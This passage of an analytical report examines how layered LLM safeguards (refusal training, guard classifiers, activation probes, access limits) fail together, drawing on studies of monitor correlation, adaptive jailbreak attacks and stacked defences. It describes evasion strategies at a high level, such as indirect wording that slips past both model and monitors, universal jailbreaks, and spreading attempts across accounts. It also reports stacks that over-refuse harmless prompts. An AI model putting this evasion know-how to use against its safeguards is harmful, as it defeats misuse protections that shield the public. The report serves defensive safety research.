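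As the wording became more indirect, every monitor flagged fewer requests and the model refused fewer. Even among the indirect requests, each monitor flagged a larger share of those the model refused than of those it answered. The ratio of these shares ranged from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3, which flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones.

### The product rule on these data

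Qwen3Guard missed 60% of the 647 indirect requests. If its misses were independent of the model's refusals, it would also have missed 60% of the 340 requests that the model answered, and 204 would have got past both layers. It actually missed 74% of those 340, or about 252. The joint miss rate was 39%, compared with the 32% that the product rule predicts.

The same calculation works for the other monitors (the figures come from rounded percentages).

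| Monitor | Miss rate on all indirect requests | Past both layers, by the product rule | Past both layers, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85% | 289 | 326 |
| Qwen3Guard | 60% | 204 | 252 |
| WildGuard | 46% | 156 | 180 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 41% | 139 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 57% | 194 | 269 |
| Attention probe | 55% | 187 | 265 |
| Latent Guard | 56% | 190 | 258 |

The product rule is least accurate for the three monitors that read Gemma's activations, where the true number is about 40% higher than the rule predicts. This makes sense because these monitors read the internal state of the same model whose refusals they are supposed to back up.

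The error is only 10% to 40% because both layers miss about half of the indirect requests, which limits how far the joint miss rate can rise above the prediction. Qwen3Guard's results are further from the product rule for the direct and blunt wordings, where each layer misses fewer requests on its own.

| Wording | Requests the model answers | Qwen3Guard's miss rate on all 647 | Past both, by the product rule | Past both, actual |
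|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 60% | 204 | 252 |
| Direct | 71 | 11% | 8 | 22 |
| Blunt | 12 | 1% | 0.1 | 3 |

The correlation between the two layers' misses is roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in all three rows. The correlation identity implies that the same correlation raises the joint miss rate above the independent prediction by a larger factor when the layers are better. The last row is based on only 12 answered requests, so its ratio is very uncertain.

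The choice of test requests matters even more. A developer who tested both layers on blunt wordings would find miss rates of about 2% and 1%, and the product rule would put the joint miss rate near 0.02%. On indirect wordings of the same requests, the joint miss rate is 39%. If a test contained all three wordings in equal numbers, the model would answer 22% of the requests and Qwen3Guard would miss 24%. Multiplying those rates predicts that 5% would get past both layers, but 14% would. Much of a request's difficulty here depends on how explicit it is, and because both layers share that difficulty, the joint miss rate is nearly three times what the product rule predicts.

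The frequency of indirect wordings in real misuse is unknown. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect on Karne's scale, but that count reflects how people write benchmarks more than how they ask for help. Gemma answered 60 of the 647 requests as originally worded.

A much smaller experiment, in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), gave a result close to independence. An input filter missed 22 of 720 prompts that benchmarks label harmful, and the model behind it answered 17 of those 22. The model answered 73% of all 720 prompts when it had no filter, so the product rule predicts 16. This is a weak test because the small model refused so little that even complete overlap would have let through only 22. The experiment also detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which sometimes counted a safe answer as a failure.

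### Explicit wording as a shared cue

Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors all treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne compared Gemma's activations on known harmful and harmless requests and found the direction in which they differ. A new request's harm reading is how far it lies along that direction, measured in standard deviations of the readings for harmless prompts.

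For requests that Gemma refused, the average reading rose from 3.1 in the indirect wording to 4.9 in the blunt one. For requests that it answered, the average stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 in every wording. Gemma refused 284 requests in the direct wording but answered them in the indirect one, and their readings fell by 2.4 although only the wording had changed. Latent Guard applies a threshold of 2.1 to this same reading, so it tends to miss the requests that Gemma answers.

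Qwen3Guard comes from a different company and has no access to Gemma's activations, yet a harm reading inside it followed a similar pattern. Across the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly, the guard's reading was 2.1 lower for the softer wording than for the blunt one.

Karne then changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly, without changing the text. As the guard processed indirect requests that Gemma answers, Karne added the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt wordings. The share of requests flagged rose from 26% to 100%, while a random change of the same size left it at 26%. The share still rose to 96% when Karne calculated the difference from harmless requests only, so activations that resemble blunt wording can produce an "unsafe" verdict even without harmful requests in the calculation.

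This is good evidence that wording drives the guard's verdict, but Karne calls it consistent with the explanation rather than proof, because it covers only one guard and one kind of intervention. Severity could also contribute if the model answers milder requests and the guards miss them. Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. In every category, the guard classifiers together still caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by factors of 1.1 to 1.9. Severity therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though requests within a category can still differ in severity. The results were similar with a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests.

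### Several monitors together

A developer might add a second monitor to catch requests that the first one misses and the model answers. Karne tried all 21 pairs of monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma refuses in the blunt wording and answers in a softer one. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 153 of them. Blocking every request that either gpt-oss-safeguard or WildGuard flagged reduced that to 108, but the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until it also flagged 1.8%, it let through 116 alone, so most of the pair's apparent gain came from flagging more.

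To keep a pair of monitors to 1% in total, each one has to flag less. Under that shared budget, the best pair in which either monitor could block a request let through 163 requests, while the best single monitor let through 153. All seven together let through 184. Averaging two monitors' scores instead beat the best single monitor for one of the 21 pairs, which let through 133.

Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than independence predicts. The excess is modest, at most about 13%, but the prediction already used each monitor's miss rate on these same 344 requests. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each miss about 1% of the blunt requests, but 51% and 71% of these 344, so most of the shared difficulty is already in the miss rates that the prediction multiplies. Even if the monitors' misses had been independent within this group, only one pair would have let through fewer than 153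 requests at the shared budget, and it would still have let through 149.

Pairs that include gpt-oss-safeguard came closest to independence, and four of the six had no more shared misses than independence predicts. The model reasons through a written policy before giving a verdict, so it may fail in a different way from the others. Its verdicts were also inconsistent, with 17% to 25% changing from one run to the next, and random mistakes overlap less with other safeguards' mistakes.

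### Retraining a guard

Karne also tried to train Qwen3Guard not to rely on the shared cue, using 450 of the requests for training and the other 197 for testing. Gemma answers 105 of the test requests when they are worded indirectly. The table's second column gives the share of those 105 that the guard catches, and the third gives its average catch rate on 24 sets of harmful requests from other benchmarks. The last two columns show how often the guard wrongly flags harmless requests, first ordinary ones in indirect wording and then ones that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

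| Training | Caught, 105 held-out requests | Caught, 24 other sets | Flagged, harmless and indirect | Flagged, harmless with an alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 44% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 46% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 64% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 55% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
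| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless verdicts | 88% | 52% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The 98% in the third row is the highest figure but probably not the most useful one. That guard was trained on indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it learned to treat indirect wording as a warning sign and flagged harmless requests too. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to its training data removed nearly all of those false alarms, and the guard still caught 89%.

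Another common remedy is to train a guard on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so that it stops flagging them. When Karne added 1,350 of these to the training in the fourth row, the average on the other 24 sets fell back to 44%, where it had started. According to Karne, these prompts are mostly indirect, so the guard learned that indirect wording means a request is safe.

The held-out test somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the same process worded the training and test requests. On other people's benchmarks, training on both kinds of request raised the catch rate from 44% to 55%, a much smaller gain than the rise from 24% to 89% on the held-out test. Even so, the guard improved where it matters most in a stack, on requests the model answers. In a second group of held-out requests, 88 that Gemma refuses when they are worded bluntly but answers when they are worded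 more softly, the share that got past the guard fell from 78% to 6%. A developer can therefore reduce correlated failure by retraining an existing layer on requests the model answers, without adding another layer.

### A probe beside a guard classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is the most encouraging case for mixing methods. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two guard classifiers of different sizes, using about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The exchanges were a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting to these classifiers during the comparison. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two classifiers rank the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger guard classifier than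 between the two guard classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe and the guard classifier make more independent errors. The rank correlation is only indirect evidence for this, because it covers every exchange, not just those a classifier misses. Averaging the scores gave more direct evidence. With each system set to refuse 0.1% of harmless prompts, the probe and the larger guard classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two guard classifiers gave only a modest improvement. The team chose and tested the weights on the same exchanges, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and guard classifier.

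In Anthropic's production cascade, the probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a guard classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic says is 87% below the refusal rate of its original classifiers.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system. The one high-risk vulnerability they found in about 198,000 attempts took 30 hours to discover, and no jailbreak got adequate answers to all eight test questions. An earlier cascade of two guard classifiers with no probe had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, with about an even chance of finding at most one. The red-teaming is good evidence that the whole system is hard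 to beat, but it can't show that the probe made the system harder to beat than the earlier cascade.

Karne's results look less favourable to probes, but they don't contradict this. When a guard classifier was paired with a probe (a monitor that reads activations), joint misses exceeded the prediction by about 3% on average, compared with 5% for two guard classifiers and 6% for two probes. These differences are small but in the same direction as Anthropic's. Karne's monitors also check only the request, whereas Anthropic's read the answer as the model writes it. A politely indirect request can still produce an explicit answer, so a classifier that reads the answer, which Karne did not test, may catch requests that all seven of Karne's monitors missed.

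*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of checks on AI agents' actions, also found that differences in method mattered. Rule-based and model-based checks were nearly uncorrelated, but pairs of model-based checks were strongly correlated.

### Models from different companies

A developer could instead build each layer on a different company's model and hope that the models make different mistakes. Several teams have measured how much mistakes differ between models, mostly on questions unrelated to misuse.

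*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies and had different designs, so better models may not bring more variety. However, the agreement rate measures how similar the models' mistakes are, while a stack's joint miss rate depends on how often two models are wrong at once.

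*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured how often models fail together. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 examples, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent voters. All nine models were wrong on 51 examples. Had they failed independently at their individual error rates of 28% to 36%, we would expect about 0.04 such examples. Kohli drew equal numbers of examples with low, medium and high disagreement among the human labellers, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. A majority vote of the nine scored 72.0%, about the same as the best single model (71.8%).

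With more models, even the measured correlations between pairs underestimate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems are few and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure shared by all 67 models.

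Choosing models from different companies reduces the correlation between their errors, but it may hardly change the joint miss rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how 15 open models from five families judged whether statements were true, using both the models' written verdicts and probes on their activations. They counted how often two models accepted the same false statement. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

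The gain is small because correlation accounted for only about half of the shared mistakes. Two imperfect judges would share the other half by chance, and how many they share that way depends on their accuracy. Accuracy also explains why probes did better than written verdicts in the same study. After adjustment for how readily each accepts statements, two models' written verdicts accepted the same 13.3% of false statements and their probes the same 9.1%, although the probes' errors were at least as correlated. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with probes and verdicts with verdicts, so their result doesn't count against pairing a probe with a separate classifier, as Anthropic does.

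Two models' probes both accepted between 0.5% and 29% of the false statements, depending on the pair of models and the set of statements. Which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

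## What changes when the attacker adapts?

A virus particle that gets past a mask does so by chance, and the next particle is no more likely to get through. A person who gets a harmful request past a safeguard can send it again, use the same disguise for a different request, or show other people how to do it. Even a refusal is useful, because the person learns that something has to change. Someone who adapts also has reason to look for a weakness that several layers share, since exploiting it takes less work than exploiting a separate one in each layer.

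Karne's results came from a fixed set of requests that nobody had designed to get through. Such tests measure how often the layers fail together on average. An adaptive attacker looks for requests that make the layers fail together, however rare, and can then send only those.

### Probability and deliberate attacks

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that an attack can be deliberate and still have uncertain timing and success. They are replying to some security specialists who objected that probabilities make no sense when attackers act on purpose. Attackers don't know the system completely, and its owner doesn't know who will attack, when, or by what method. Littlewood and Strigini compare this with software bugs, which make a program fail every time the same conditions recur, though nobody can predict when that will be.

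Deliberate attacks differ from accidents after the first success. Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. A security estimate therefore has to cover both how long it takes someone to find a new hole and how much people exploit it before the fix. A miss rate measured before the discovery can't predict how often people will succeed after it.

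Attackers also choose which kinds of attack to send. Littlewood and Strigini take the covariance formula for layers with different weak points and apply it to two intrusion detection systems, which are programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. They suggest sorting attacks into types narrow enough that the two systems fail independently within each type. The joint miss rate is then

joint miss rate = Σ sᵢ × aᵢ × bᵢ

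where sᵢ is the share of attacks that are of type i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two systems' miss rates for that type. The table applies this to two imaginary safeguards, X and Y.

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | X misses | Y misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 26% | 26% | 1.8% |

X and Y complement each other so well on types 1 and 2 that the stack misses only 1.8% of attacks, while the product rule predicts 7%. But if attackers notice that type 3 works best and send only that, the joint miss rate rises fivefold, to 9%. Each safeguard's own miss rate rises only from 26% to 30%, so a developer who monitored them separately might not notice the change. A cautious developer could plan for 9%, since no mixture of these three types produces a higher joint miss rate. But that limit holds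 only if the list of types is complete, and an adaptive attacker may well invent a fourth.

Littlewood and Strigini advise making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Karne did something similar by retraining a guard on requests that the model answers.

How much redundancy helps also depends on what the attacker is trying to exploit. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the Internet's 13 root name servers, the computers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The service survives as long as one of them works. Attacking all 13 buildings, or guessing 13 separate passwords, takes close to 13 times the effort of doing it once. But if all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has used it to take over one server can take over the other 12 with hardly any extra work.

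### One jailbreak for many requests

A universal jailbreak is the closest equivalent in AI models to a flaw in every server. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests safeguards, calls it a "reusable key" and counts a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. A universal jailbreak that gets harmful answers out of the complete product has by definition beaten every layer.

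Suppose a stack has a joint miss rate of 0.2% on ordinary harmful requests, and somebody finds a jailbreak that gets 75% of requests through. If a share s of all harmful requests use it, then

joint miss rate = (1 − s) × 0.2% + s × 75%

The joint miss rate rises from 0.2% to 0.95% when s is 1%, and to 7.7% when s is 10%. The layers have not changed, so tests with the old requests would still give 0.2%.

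A universal jailbreak also makes different users succeed or fail together. Suppose 1,000 people each make 50 attempts to find one, and each attempt has a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. On average they make one discovery, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If the person who finds it uses it once and tells nobody, one harmful answer gets out. If everybody learns of it and sends one request, about 750 harmful answers get out. The chance that nobody finds a jailbreak is 37% in both cases, so a developer who tracked only the chance of a first success would see no difference. An unusually heavy emitter in a classroom links everyone's infection risks in the same way.

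How widely a jailbreak works and how easily others can obtain it therefore matter as much as whether it exists. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock requests that are probably harmless, from narrow ones that unlock a specific harmful behaviour and universal ones that unlock a whole class. When Anthropic announced on 30 June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 would return, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. Anthropic later published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that rates breadth and discoverability separately. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets zero for breadth, and one that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability. The overall rating can also rise if combining a jailbreak with other known ones creates a greater risk.

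Developers can break the link between users by patching the jailbreak, which brings s back towards zero. But the classifier that Anthropic trained against the bypass reported by Amazon also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed stated the correlation identity for two layers and also attacked seven safeguards, separately and as a stack. They chose to protect Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, because its refusal training is weak and nobody can measure how failures overlap when there are hardly any. The test covered 100 harmful behaviours, each a specific kind of help that the model should refuse to give.

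Two families of automated attack, here called A and B, each ran three times with different random choices. Both tailored their prompts to the safeguard in place. Family B used a different method and tried about a thirtieth as many prompts as family A. The table gives the share of the 300 attempts (100 behaviours, three runs) that ended in a harmful answer.

| Safeguard in place | What it does | Family A | Family B |
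|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's activations at an early stage | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal instruction | Tells the model to refuse harmful requests | 75% | 7% |
| Odd-text check | Flags unusual strings of characters | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | Reads the model's activations halfway through | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
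| Vote over altered copies | Runs several altered copies of the request and follows the majority | 65% | 19% |
| Guard classifier | Judges the request and the answer | 3% | 19% |

Five of the seven made no measurable difference to family A. The voting safeguard helped a little and the guard classifier helped enormously.

These safeguards did stop other requests. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 that family A had optimised against it. At the same setting, the likelihood filter stopped every prompt from an older, fixed attack and none from family A, which is an extreme case of Littlewood and Strigini's point about the mix of attacks.

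### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that people may mean when they say that safeguards fail together.

1. The safeguards are vulnerable on the same behaviours. To measure this, a tester attacks each safeguard separately, with prompts tailored to it, and compares the lists of behaviours that got through.
2. The safeguards miss the same prompt. The correlation identity is about this quantity, and measuring it requires giving every safeguard identical input.
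3. An attacker defeats the assembled stack. A developer ultimately cares about this one.

Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same behaviours without failing on the same prompts, and neither measurement shows whether an attacker could find new prompts that beat both. For example, two safeguards might fail on the same ten behaviours, while each stops every prompt that beats the other. The stack might be very strong, or an attacker might find new prompts that get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work measured vulnerability on the same behaviours but described it as failure on the same inputs.

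### Estimates for the assembled stack

With all seven safeguards, family A got harmful answers on 2.3% of attempts, compared with 3% against the guard classifier alone. That is two fewer successes in 300 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. Because this comparison reveals little about how layers combine, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of the other six safeguards.

| Way of estimating the six-layer stack, family A | Share of attempts that succeed |
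|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Counting behaviours that got past all six when attacked separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |
| The best single safeguard of the six, alone | 65% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the last three figures. The 14% comes from multiplying the rates in their table (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 × 0.65) and does not appear in their paper. The six-layer stack reduced successful attacks by less than a quarter, whereas that estimate implies a reduction of about four fifths, from 74% to 14%.

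Most of that error probably comes from counting the same failures six times, rather than from correlation between the safeguards. Family A failed on 26% of attempts even when the model had no safeguards, and each of the six rates includes those failures. Dividing each rate by 74% removes them and leaves the share of otherwise successful attacks that each safeguard let through. Treating the two shares that come out slightly above 100% as exactly 100%, five safeguards let through at least 97% of these attacks, and the voting safeguard let through 88%. Multiplying all six shares together and then by 74%, so that the original failures count once, gives 62%. This is close to the measured 57%, which has a 95% interval of 51% to 62%. The product rule works well here with the corrected rates because the safeguards added so little protection. A developer who multiplied the published attack success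 rates without this correction would still have got 14%.

The 47% is too low for a different reason. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the safeguards interact when they run together, in ways that separate tests can't detect. Luck may also explain much of the gap. An automated attack makes random choices, so it can fail on a behaviour in one run and succeed in the next. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on about 74% of behaviours, and the correlation between their results was 0.62. The correlation identity implies that both runs succeeded on only 67%. Counting only shared successes therefore lowers the rate by seven points even with no safeguards in place. For the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked as assembled stacks, the measured rate exceeded the overlap by a similar amount, seven to nine points.

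Whatever the cause, the overlap overestimated protection in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger safeguard alone. For these safeguards, adding a second layer would have used more computing and caused more false refusals, with no measurable gain in protection.

### A control for shared difficulty

Failures seem strongly correlated in the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard classifier. When family A attacked each safeguard separately, the correlation between two safeguards' failures across behaviours averaged 0.585 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This could mean that the safeguards share blind spots.

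Another possible explanation is that some behaviours are easier to get out of the model than others, and every run tends to succeed on those. The two runs against the unprotected model suggest this. Their correlation was 0.62 although neither run involved a safeguard, so the safeguards can't have caused it. Eckhardt and Lee described the same shared difficulty for software.

Five of the 15 pairs had a correlation above 0.62, by at most 0.026. That excess is well within the noise, since the correlations in three comparisons between runs on the unprotected model ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour got through with no safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so the difficulty of the behaviours accounts for about 71% of the correlation. A second method gave 83%.

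The safeguards are still far from independent, because a correlation of around 0.6 is large whatever its cause. The control is also limited, because most of these safeguards did nothing against family A. Attacking two ineffective safeguards separately amounts to attacking the unprotected model twice, so their correlation should be near 0.62. The experiment therefore gives little information about whether two effective safeguards of different kinds would miss the same attacks.

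To compare the safeguards on identical prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from all the attacks and gave each one to every safeguard. The guard classifier blocked 786 of them, while the early probe and the likelihood filter blocked none. Because the probe and the filter both passed on whatever the model answered, their results had a correlation of exactly 1, which is not evidence that these two very different methods catch the same attacks.

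They repeated the test on Llama-2-7B, another small model from 2023 that refuses far more. There the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of these would have failed anyway, so the correlation between the results with and without the probe was 0.965. Karne found the same pattern with unoptimised requests, where monitors mostly caught what the model already refused. A developer who judged the probe by the number of attacks it blocked would badly overestimate its contribution.

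### The guard classifier against another attack

The guard classifier let through 3% of family A's attempts and 19% of family B's. Family B tried far fewer prompts, so extra effort can't explain its higher rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed rightly say that a diversity figure means little unless we know which attacker produced it.

The guard made little difference against family B, which succeeded in 67 of 300 attempts against the unprotected model and 58 of 300 against the guard. Against family A, it had cut successes from 222 to 9. The paper argues that the guard was still useful because 81% of family B's attempts failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all.

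An attacker who could use both families would have got past the guard on 64 of the 300 attempts (21%). Of these, 55 succeeded only with family B and six only with family A. A developer who had tested the guard with family A alone would have expected nine successes.

The refusal instruction, by contrast, had no effect on family A but cut family B's success rate from 22% to 7%, a larger reduction than any other safeguard achieved. The two safeguards seem to fail against different attacks, so combining them might protect against both families much better than either one does alone. This remains a guess because Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't report how the complete stack performed against family B, and with more prompts family B might have got past the instruction as well. That possibility of better combined protection is still a reason not to drop a layer just because it failed against one attacker.

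### False refusals in the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the stack on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful behaviours. When they tested the seven safeguards separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of the prompts. The assembled stack refused 83.

With the safeguards stacked, the model refused 23 prompts that it answered under each safeguard alone. Two of the safeguards change the model's input. The refusal instruction adds text to the conversation, and the voting safeguard replaces the request with altered copies. Together they caused refusals that neither caused by itself. The probes were also measuring the model's activations on this changed input.

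This result goes against what the correlation in false refusals would suggest. If the safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently at their separate rates, about 81% would have gone unanswered. They tended to refuse the same prompts, which lowered the expected figure to 60%, so here the overlap helped. But interactions between the layers then added more false refusals than the overlap had removed.

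On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, the stack refused 398 (99.5%), compared with the 90% predicted from the individual safeguards. Both sets contain prompts that look suspicious, so neither set's refusal rate should be taken as an estimate for ordinary users. Each safeguard with an adjustable threshold was set to block 1% of general instructions, but at that setting the middle probe blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts. A developer who checked for false refusals only on everyday traffic would miss how often the stack wrongly refuses people who work on sensitive subjects.

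The stack without the guard classifier is the worst case. It refused 82% of the harmless counterparts, so the added layers had made the model close to useless for legitimate questions in these areas. Family A still succeeded on 57% of the harmful behaviours.

### How far these results carry over

Both models are small and more than three years old, and the two attack families cover much less than a determined person might try. Each attack used a single message instead of a conversation. An automated grader judged the answers, and a second grader agreed with it on 78% to 87% of a sample from Vicuna. That is too little agreement to compare the six weaker safeguards closely, but it can't explain the gap between 3% and 74%.

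Parts of the method also stop working when safeguards are good. On Llama-2, family A succeeded on only about 15% of attempts without any safeguards and on none of 300 against the full stack. The control became too unstable to use, with correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17 in three comparisons. The stack also refused every harmless prompt in both sets. Some comparisons still worked, including the one for the six-layer stack, which agreed with the result on Vicuna. Family A succeeded on 6.3% of attempts, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the overlap of separate attacks. The best single safeguard let through 5.3%, about the same as all six together.

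The voting safeguard may even have made Llama-2 less safe. In one test on the same 100 prompts, the model gave harmful answers to 42 without the safeguard and 53 with it. The difference could be chance, but the safeguard could plausibly have caused it. If altering a request makes the model more likely to answer, most of the altered copies get an answer and the vote favours a harmful one. An extra layer normally can't weaken an any-block stack, but this one changes the model's input.

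So the exact percentages probably don't apply to today's leading models, whose developers use much stronger classifiers. But other testers have defeated whole pipelines. *STACK* (2025) defeated one built from open safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute automated an attack that defeated a commercial defence after it had withstood over 3,700 hours of human testing.

### Is it worth measuring correlation against an intelligent opponent?

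Some people object that measuring correlated failure is pointless when the opponent is intelligent. In an accident, several layers fail together by chance, so it makes sense to measure how often that happens. But an attacker can search for a request that gets past every layer, even if no request in the developer's tests did. A low correlation on last month's traffic would then not be reassuring. They conclude that developers should concentrate on one very strong layer, because anyone skilled enough to beat one mediocre safeguard will soon beat five.

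Alotaibi and Ahmed's results partly support the objection. Attack family A succeeded on 57% of behaviours against six weak layers, but on only 3% against one good classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed also accept that the theory of redundant systems assumes a fixed mixture of demands, whereas an attacker who can see what the layers share chooses the mixture. But the good classifier was nearly useless against family B, so relying on one strong layer is also risky. A developer can't know that a layer is strong against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

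Correlations measured on ordinary traffic still apply to people who don't adapt, such as someone who asks once in plain words and gives up after a refusal, because they face the stack that the developer tested. Measurements for people who do adapt have to include an attacker, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend attacking the complete stack and naming the attack alongside any result.

Extra layers can also slow an adaptive attacker. If three layers have separate flaws and each takes about 100 attempts to beat, the attacker needs about 300 attempts. The effort adds up across layers instead of multiplying, so the total is far lower than a developer might expect from the product rule. The extra effort can still be enough to make some people give up. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that testers took about five hours to jailbreak a model on biological misuse, where its developer had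 invested in protection, and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

Failed attempts also give the developer a chance to notice the attacker. If each one carries a 1% chance that somebody notices and intervenes, an attacker who makes 100 failed attempts goes unnoticed 37% of the time, and one who makes 300 goes unnoticed 5% of the time. The chance of staying hidden does multiply from layer to layer. If each of three layers takes 100 failed attempts to beat, that chance is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.05. This benefit disappears if the layers share a flaw, because an attacker who has beaten one layer then needs hardly any more attempts to beat the others.

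A stack's protection also depends on where the attacker practises. FAR.AI expects people whose requests fail on one model to try several others until they give up, attract attention or find a weaker model. In its July 2026 tests, it found a universal jailbreak for the weakest of four leading models for $58. It found none for the two strongest, and estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000 to do so. An attacker who can get the same help from the weakest model doesn't have to get past the stronger models' safeguards. If only a stronger model will do, the attacker will attract less attention when the failed attempts come from many accounts that nobody can connect.

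## Do access limits and account bans add independent protection?

Access limits act on people, unlike filters and refusal training, which act on requests. An identity check keeps some people out, a rate limit caps how many requests an account can send, and a ban stops an account from making more attempts. All three reduce the number of attempts, N, without changing the miss rate per attempt. In the infection model, they correspond to sending people home from a classroom or shortening the lesson, while filters correspond to masks.

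The expected number of harmful answers is the number of attempts, N, times the joint miss rate, so a cut in N multiplies the protection from the other layers. But an identity check that prevents 900 of 1,000 attempts reduces the expected number tenfold only if the other layers stop the remaining 100 as reliably as they would have stopped the 900 it prevented.

A rate limit mainly delays harmful answers. At the example stack's joint miss rate of 0.2%, someone who sends 1,000 requests in a day has an 86% chance of getting at least one harmful answer that day. A cap of 50 requests a day reduces the daily chance to under 10%, but after 20 days the person has sent 1,000 requests and the total chance is again 86%. The delay helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as the account being banned, the safeguards being patched or the person giving up.

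### Vetted access for cybersecurity and biology

Vetted-access programmes have the strictest identity checks. The developer examines who people are and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for those it approves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
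| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models, and access to specialised cyber models |

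Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls its testers' devices. A testing firm must supply evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government review every application for Specialized Access together.

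OpenAI requires individual members to verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The key matters because someone else could steal an account after its owner has been vetted.

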